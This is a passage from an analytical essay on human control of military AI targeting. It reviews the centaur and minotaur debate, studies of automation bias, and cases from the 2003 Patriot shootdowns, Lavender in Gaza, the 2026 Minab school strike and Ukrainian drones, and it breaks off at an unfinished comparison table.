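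This change can happen without anyone ordering it. The two philosophers describe a headset that marks threats for an infantry squad. At first, soldiers treat the marks as advice. But the software has more sensors than any soldier, and once it has proved reliable, a soldier who ignores it may endanger the rest of the squad. Eventually the marks effectively become orders, even though the soldiers still fire the rifles themselves.

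Such a squad would meet any rule that only requires a person to approve each attack, because a soldier pulls the trigger every time. This makes the minotaur a more serious problem for human control than a weapon that fires by itself, which at least falls under the Pentagon's directive. But the soldier can often see the person he is about to shoot, which is an advantage over an analyst with a list of targets.

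Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the C-RAM and the Phalanx are already minotaurs, because their operators are unlikely to contradict them. Sparrow and Henschke give no figures on how often operators refuse, and a high approval rate would not settle the question, because if the gun is almost always right, careful and inattentive operators will both approve nearly everything. Only the operators' behaviour when the gun is wrong would show whether the team is a centaur or a minotaur.

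Their ethical case for minotaurs is that these teams may win battles and save soldiers' lives, including by preventing attacks on friendly forces. They worry that a machine would treat the people it commands merely as tools, and that nobody could reason with it or ask it to justify an order. But they acknowledge that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths without explanation, and they think it is hard to condemn machines that give orders to people while permitting machines that kill people.

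The contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is, they concede, "undoubtedly overdrawn". It depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad that follows a machine's directions is a minotaur, but the officer who assigned the machine its mission may lead a larger centaur. Even then, human control is not complete, because someone who sets the goal for a week of fighting has not judged any of the individual attacks, and Article 36 wanted human control over each one.

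### Scharre's answer

In June 2023 Scharre and Sparrow debated the two models in *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*, a US Army War College podcast. Scharre called the minotaur article "great" and did not try to show that machines would stay subordinate. He also gave up the chess example, saying that programs had become so good that "the human just gets in the way". He mentioned Kasparov's replacement for the centaur, a "shepherd" who chooses an AI system for each job and leaves the system to do it.

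He defended human control with two other arguments. First, he said people should ask whether there are tasks "that only humans should do", even if machines could do them, as well as who performs a task better. Decisions to use force are the essence of the military profession, and soldiers may have good reasons to keep making them. Second, he argued that societies choose how to adopt a technology. For example, China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, although the technology is much the same.

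This differs from Scharre's 2016 argument that a military could keep human control because the human-machine team would fight better. In the debate, he allowed that a military might have to keep people in charge of some decisions even if machines made them more effectively. That may well be right, but it means that militaries sometimes do have to choose between control and performance. Scharre described this tension, noting that a country that fights less effectively "could lose everything".

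Sparrow argued that if an enemy hands command to machines and starts winning, a government will find it hard to refuse to do the same because following a machine's orders is dehumanising. It might adopt AI command merely because it believed the enemy had. He also doubted that people could take back control later, because generals who stop making decisions in real wars will lose the skill.

Neither Sparrow nor Scharre treated the outcome as inevitable. Sparrow had asked defence experts who praised autonomy whether they would build their next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said they would. Scharre said that militaries were adopting AI much more slowly than their speeches suggested, and put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Slow adoption is a weak safeguard now that the White House has ordered the military to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

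Scharre also wrote that companies had to slow down the AI they trained to play computer war games, because at full speed its units could dodge every shot. He expected militaries to welcome the speed but distrust the strange long-term strategies these systems also find. If so, militaries would hand over the fast decisions first and keep people for the slow ones, which is roughly the division the centaur model recommends. But their reason would be caution, and machines might be better at the slow decisions too.

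Sparrow's one firm limit was that no government should start a war on the basis of a machine's choice. He recognised that the reasons for giving machines command of a battle apply equally to a first strike, so such a limit needs a justification other than how well machines perform.

### Headquarters and the people inside the team

Military writers have since extended the centaur model from operating weapons to planning in headquarters. *Strategic Centaurs*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, proposes that planners work with AI that draws on curated and up-to-date data. It predicts that this will make strategic decisions faster and more accurate, provided that armies also change their planning culture and the education of senior officers. The institute's *Neocentaur* extends the idea from strategy to campaigns and individual battles.

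Planning suits a human-machine team better than missile defence does in one respect, because staff have hours or days to question the software's proposals. But *Neocentaur* also observes that generative AI now appears to outperform people in creative functions. In 2015, Scharre assigned judgement and creativity to the human. If machines take over creative work as well, the planner is left to choose the goals and reject bad plans, and a planner who could not have produced a plan may struggle to spot its faults.

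Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, prefers to start from the relationship between a person and a working dog, and would call the person a "handler" instead of a user. Handlers have to learn how a particular animal behaves, decide when to rely on it and remain responsible for what it does. This comparison describes systems that adapt and that nobody fully understands more accurately than the centaur does, because a handler is not physically joined to the animal. It fits a drone that people release after studying its limits. It is less reassuring in one way, because a handler can usually call a dog back, which may not be possible with such a drone.

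Wood also distinguishes between kinds of trust that people can confuse when they call humans and machines a "team". One weapon might find and hit vehicles reliably but take no account of civilians beside them. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. The first would look like the better teammate if success were measured only by the number of vehicles destroyed.

Working in such a team can also harm the human operator. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article published by Marine Corps University, discusses the risk of moral injury, the lasting distress of people who believe they took part in something wrong. An operator who approved a machine's mistaken proposal may feel that he killed civilians, even if he could not realistically have recognised the mistake. Removing the operator would spare him this distress, but someone would still have sent the weapon.

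Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, is more concerned that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility, which he thinks is the most pressing danger. Calling humans and machines a team can encourage this if it suggests that the machine shares the blame. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a later War College podcast, Henschke raised a similar question about what machine command, as in minotaur teams, would mean for legitimacy. Soldiers accept orders from officers who hold their authority under law and can lose it, and it is unclear what would give a machine the same standing.

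### Where the choice is real

The claim of a false choice is right for some tasks, and at present probably for many, because a government can have both precision and human control. People have used guided missiles for decades without giving up the decision to attack, even though the aiming is automated. They can also keep that decision when software searches for targets, if someone has the time and information to reject what it finds.

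Scharre's argument is weakest where a person has no time to act or no way to reach the weapon. A Phalanx crew facing a dozen missiles must either let the gun fire by itself or accept a greater risk of being hit. When a Harpy drone finds a radar behind heavy jamming, no one can approve the attack. Better design can make these cases rarer by keeping a crewed vehicle in range or limiting where the drone may search, but it won't eliminate them.

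Between these extremes, the answer depends on whether the human still improves the result, which can change with each new software version. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a person in the loop sometimes worsens a system's performance, and that human control can be an illusion that distracts from other safeguards. The analyst with a list of targets has the best conditions for working as a centaur, because no missile is approaching and the telephone works. But the same analyst can become part of a minotaur if a commander demands six hundred approvals in a shift.

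Performance was never the only argument for having a person make the decision to kill. If only a person should make that decision, a military should keep a person in that role even when a machine would win more battles, and it should admit the disadvantage. Scharre's 2016 argument made human control attractive to armed forces because it implied that they would lose nothing. Under his 2023 position, they would have to accept a possible loss, which is harder to sell to a general but does not depend on machines remaining brittle.

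## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Researchers can test a prediction of Scharre's 2016 argument, that a person and a machine together should do better than either alone. But anyone who wants a human supervisor as a safeguard needs to know specifically how often people notice that the machine is wrong. A team may beat an unaided person simply because its software is good, even if the human lets most of its mistakes through.

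### Teams compared with their stronger member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Across 370 comparisons, human-AI teams scored on average 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

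The result depended on which member was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One of the pooled experiments, for example, used the same interface for different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

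This fits the history of chess, where people stopped adding anything once the programs became good enough. However, in more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, as Scharre recommended. Their teams gained 0.22 on average, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better member working alone, this time by 0.35. Teams that divided the work did better on both measures, though these experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The shortfall rests on only 171 comparisons, because few researchers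 tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human checks, so some figures may be wrong. Even so, two nearly separate sets of studies, on different generations of AI, show the same pattern.

Trials with doctors show that access to an accurate AI can do little to improve human decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In later trials AI did improve physicians' results, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

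Published results from military trials focus more on speed. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which battle managers planned responses with and without AI tools. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that in the first experiment the tools cut decision time to about a seventh, with machine errors "on par with human error". In the second, Henley (2025) writes, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone. The tools also proposed bad or nonsensical options, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Someone has to pick these out from 30 times as many options, and the published figures do not show how often the battle managers did so.

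### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a tractor that software has labelled a tank. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement.

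Researchers usually measure these by asking people for an answer, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and seeing whether they change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds in which they identified a partly hidden aircraft shown for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

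Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and the results matched their prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Confidence in the task also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

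Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, however. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI improved people's judgement rather than just making them stubborn. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

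In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, though these percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores. These estimates count only changed answers, so they leave out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI.

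Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Cadets are also a selected group, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

Their finding on algorithm aversion is less convincing. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number expected if every easy round with AI advice was counted (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), including rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

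### Decisions to shoot or strike

The most realistic test of target approval is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that giving participants more detailed information closed the gap between the two sources.

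The study is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to software. It is weaker evidence on whether they catch the software's errors, because its main comparison is between sources of information. A person who distrusts all of a machine's proposals will stop some bad strikes without being able to tell which ones are bad. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

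*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an American experiment with a contrasting result. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation that left them uncertain about what they had seen. A robot then disagreed at random, and participants reversed their identifications, although random disagreement gave them no reason to do so. The West Point cadets may have been swayed less because they could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

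*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an experiment with officer trainees in Australia. The trainees watched short films of a person approaching a patrol and were asked whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those image-recognition software would add, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference for 54 trainees who saw clear footage or for another 27 who saw blurred footage. With only 27 people, the second round could easily have missed a moderate effect.

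The same experiment shows the opposite failure. One of the approaching figures carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. The researchers estimated that, in clear footage, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly about the rifle but only a 32% chance for the camera, so most would have shot someone holding a camera. Correct labels did not significantly help. Trainees also remained very confident in their wrong decisions, which makes them less likely to look for a second opinion.

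### Experience, effort and fatigue

Expertise gives only partial protection against a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

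The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A targeting screen that requires one click to approve a target but a written reason to reject it would create the same incentive.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, did not find that time pressure made people defer to machines more often. Wrong advice misled participants about as often with a time limit as without one, but when it did, their performance suffered more under the limit. The researchers think the way they simulated time pressure may partly explain the result.

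In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats with or without software that marked possible targets. The marks did not improve detection at times of day when participants were alert. As participants tired, their performance with the marks held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

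Suppose software makes 100 proposals, five of which are wrong, and a supervisor catches 40% of the wrong ones. Three wrongful attacks then go ahead instead of five. That rate of catching errors is close to what the very experienced radiologists managed and about twice what the inexperienced ones did.

Rejecting a good proposal is also an error, and rejecting two of the 95 good ones (about 2.1%) would bring the total number of errors back to five. People can reject good advice much more often than that. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who received an automated aid's advice on which way to manoeuvre followed it 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they rejected about 25% of the good advice and 43% of the bad. The last row of the table applies those rates to the 100 proposals.

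| Supervisor | Wrongful attacks | Good proposals rejected | Total errors | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.0% |
| Catches 40% of errors, rejects 1% of good proposals | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Catches 40% of errors, rejects 10% of good proposals | 3 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 3.4% |
| Rates from the manoeuvring experiment | 2.8 | 23.5 | 26.3 | 3.8% |

The supervisor in the last row blocks about 11 good attacks for every wrongful attack blocked. Wrongful attacks fall mostly because the supervisor approves fewer attacks overall. If the supervisor had rejected the same number of proposals at random, about 3.7 wrongful attacks would have gone ahead, compared with 2.8 after review.

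The calculation assumes that the number of proposals stays the same, which it may not. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and software that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If supervisors let through three wrongful attacks per 100 proposals, and the military attacked every approved target, there would be about 550 wrongful attacks a year. A human process that was wrong 10% of the time would produce ten. The software and its supervisors would make fewer errors per target but kill far more people by mistake. Shereshevsky's own concern is that even lawful attacks could cause much more destruction when armed forces no longer run out of targets. He presents this as a theoretical argument, which the Israeli experiments did not test.

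### Remedies

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, summarises earlier research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and the one with cadets decided first, so both experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice that they see from the start. An analyst with a list of targets cannot decide first, because the software has already selected what to look at. The screen could still hide the label until the analyst had described what was in the imagery, but this would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

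Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the evidence for them is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference to team performance. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but that doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. When the AI is wrong, several experiments suggest that they don't:

- In one trial that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.
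- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers.
- In the manoeuvring experiment, people followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time when the aid was more transparent and 51.3% when it was not, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Trusting the Tool* offers a reason for the mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone, and otherwise they can increase it. An analyst can check an explanation that points to a gun barrel in the image, but one that refers to a pattern in a man's phone calls may sound convincing without giving the analyst anything to check. The Israeli result is also consistent with this, since extra information made people more willing to accept the software's proposals,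 which is an improvement only if the proposals are good.

Showing people a confidence rating for the software's advice does not seem to help them much. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing uncrewed vehicles used automated advice more accurately when they could see more about how it worked, but a confidence rating brought no benefit. The 0.94 confidence rating that The Cove's imaginary Australian officer sees on screen may therefore do little to help the officer decide.

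The case for training rests mostly on comparisons between people who already differ. The cadets did well, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they also learn about its limits. But in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI switched more often than those with almost none. If people follow the same pattern as they are trained, a one-day introduction could make operators more trusting. The survey can't show whether this would happen, because it did not track anyone through a course.

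Feedback has the clearest effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with chatbots, some of which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently right one. Participants who got no feedback could not tell good advisers from bad ones, and the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the right one.

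This remedy is hard to apply in war. After the Spiderweb attack, analysts could not agree on how many large aircraft on open tarmac had been destroyed. It is much harder to establish whether a man killed in a building was a fighter, and the answer may come months later or never. A military could give operators feedback in exercises by mixing in targets it has already identified, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans. But the operators would learn how the software fails in exercises, and it may fail differently against an enemy trying to deceive it.

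### Differences between the laboratory and combat

Wrong advice is much more common in these experiments than a military would tolerate. It made up about half of the advice in the aircraft task and 30% of the later suggestions to the radiologists. Researchers need frequent errors to get measurable results, but those errors probably also keep people more alert than a nearly faultless machine would.

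Real danger could make people either more or less cautious about software. Nobody in these experiments could kill or be killed, and West Point cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The Israeli results suggest that people become more cautious about software when many civilians are at risk. Someone who expects a rocket to land in the next minute may feel differently, and no ethical experiment can reproduce that danger.

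Participants also answered individually. In a headquarters, a commander may praise the analyst who clears the list fastest, or standing orders may tell analysts to accept any target above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues note that such orders could cause harm even if no individual operator had automation bias. An experiment on individuals would miss such effects, and the researchers suggest testing teams instead.

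Almost all experiments on advice begin when a proposal appears on the screen, but War on the Rocks warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. An analyst might reject every wrong target on a list and still not know that the software had left out a better one or a report that a family had moved into the building.

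## Human control in actual wars

In a war, unlike in an experiment, often nobody knows which of the machine's proposals are wrong, so it is hard to count the errors that supervisors catch. But the same five questions apply to any attack: who could decide, what they knew, how long they had, whether they could refuse and what went wrong. The answers are most certain for the Patriot missile batteries of 2003, because two official bodies published findings about them. For later wars, the answers come mostly from anonymous sources.

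### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of the jet's flight path and because it did not answer electronic requests to identify itself.

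The soldiers in the battery decided to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that they had about a minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a much shorter time, under ten seconds. The soldiers could have waited, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system.

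The crew had almost nothing to check the software against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the fuller picture of the airspace that other units shared. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the battery's identification modes, and the jet's own transponder had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, covering types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. So the crew approved the attack based on the same radar track that the software had misclassified.

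A day later an American F-16 pilot made the opposite mistake. His cockpit instruments warned him that an air-defence radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". No one gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had started an attack without realising it, unlike the crew of the first battery, who had approved a wrongful one.

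The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's identification equipment worked poorly, that units did not share enough information, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place. Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified only one flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly half the time.

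The board wanted operators to be more involved in running the battery. The British findings suggest this would help only if the operators had information the software lacked.

### Lavender in Gaza

Most public information about Lavender, an Israeli system for listing suspected militants, comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

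According to the officers, the army approved wide use of these lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He mainly checked that the person was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. This check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker whose communications looked like a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name. The officers mentioned both of these last two kinds of error.

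If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Marking a person was only one step towards a strike, and nobody has shown how many of these 3,700 the army attacked.

The officer may have had time to spend more than 20 seconds on each name. Reviewing 60 names at that speed takes 20 minutes, whereas an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. He probably had other duties, but the officers also described superiors who kept demanding more targets. Such pressure affects whether a reviewer feels free to refuse, and a rule setting a minimum review time would not change that.

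The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists, that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides may partly be describing the same software differently, since a database that combines many sources can also produce a score. However, their accounts of the human review conflict. Records of how long each officer kept an entry open and what else he looked at would help settle that, but they are not public.

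Software errors would explain only part of the harm the officers described. They said the army was prepared to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and often attacked suspects while they were at home with their families. The military replied that it weighs military advantage against civilian harm separately for each target. If the officers are right, people set the limits on civilian deaths, and many civilians would have died even if the target list had contained no errors.

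### The Minab school and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets at once and staff could have prepared part of the list long before the war.

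Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role, in which Claude is used with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Both accounts support the claim that American forces used AI in targeting, but neither connects Claude to any particular mistake.

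On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go as high as about 180, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

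#### What official inquiries have found

In September, the UN mission reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces attacked the school and that the attack was a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It found no sign of military use of the building. It also concluded that the Americans knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Recklessness is more serious than negligence, which is usually not enough for a war crime.

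The mission asked the American side for information and meetings but got no response (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*), so its conclusions about what American staff knew depend on outside evidence. A passage quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) cites civil society organisations that considered failures of verification, including the use of outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

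The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry into the attack on a school in Iran. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported, citing one unnamed official, that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, which ran the war, has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

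An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. If so, doubt about whether a strike took place there cannot explain the long delay.

#### How the school became a target

The more detailed claims all come from unnamed sources, usually as reported by a single news organisation. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg links this to staff cuts and decisions about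 their team's role.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes to the building in 2019, but the military's systems were not connected and the note went unseen. The New York Times adds that Iran's navy, to which the site had belonged, had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. An old record of a minor naval site could therefore easily stay uncorrected until the military considered attacking it.

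Three of CNN's sources instead said that the platform for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored these for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since the staff might have known that the record was old without knowing that the building had become a school. But if CNN's sources are right, the people who approved the strike are more to blame, because they would have had a reason to look again. The CNN account also fits the UN mission's finding of recklessness better.

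The UN mission gives another reason for the strike. According to Reuters, it found that the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The staff could have postponed an attack on a supposed naval facility until someone had looked at recent pictures, but they would have had less time to strike a commander, who might have left within the hour.

#### Whether AI caused the strike

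In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably an ordinary human error. Bloomberg's sources later said Maven had played a larger part. The two accounts are partly compatible. A person compiling a list by hand from the same records could have included the same building, but the software may have made the error less likely to be caught, if staff checked less because they trusted the recommendation or because the list came faster than they could review it.

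To establish that, investigators would have to find out whether staff would have rechecked the site under the older, slower procedure. The evidence made public so far does not show whether they would have. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this does not settle the question either. People also make the decision in Bloomberg's account, and the important question is how much they knew at the time.

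On 11 March a group of senators, including Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the defence secretary asking about the school bombing and other civilian casualties. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites their letter in asking whether analysts have the ability and capacity to assess AI recommendations and intervene. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. He was speaking about such systems in general and gave no figure for this war.

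Central Command has since changed its procedures, working with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the Maven software, on dozens of changes that help analysts spot inconsistent intelligence and tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the underlying databases. If staff have been ignoring warnings, as CNN's sources say, adding more will help only if that changes.

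Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, sees the biggest risk in failing to study a strike afterward. He told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. Feedback of this kind made people better at judging AI advice in experiments, but in Minab it has been slow to reach the public, at least.

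### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

With many small drones in Ukraine, a person picks the target before the software takes over, which is the reverse of the order in Gaza and Iran. The pilot flies by video and marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then keeps the marked shape in the centre of the picture and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her work draws on interviews with people in Ukraine's armed forces and defence industry. Official inquiries have added little to what is known about these attacks.

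The pilot sees the target on live video and can refuse to attack by not marking it. Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time a soldier might climb out of the vehicle with his hands up, or the software might start following a similar vehicle next to it. The pilot would see neither, because the video is lost along with the controls. But little usually changes in 18 seconds, and the pilot has exercised about as much control as someone who launches a fire-and-forget missile.

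When a drone goes on to look for a new target, its operators may have chosen only a stretch of road and a type of vehicle, and they cannot know who will be driving there. The reports of civilians killed by autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 leave unclear what people had told the drones to attack, which is the most important fact for judging human control.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a danger familiar from semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. The comparison is apt in at least one respect. Better guidance cannot correct the human mistake when a drone accurately follows a vehicle its pilot has misidentified, or when a cruise missile accurately hits a school.

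### Approval without control

An approval is nominal if the person giving it lacks the time, the information or the freedom to refuse. Which of these was missing varied from case to case.

| | Patriot crew, 23 March 2003 | Officer reviewing Lavender's list | Staff who approved the Minab strike | Ukrainian pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
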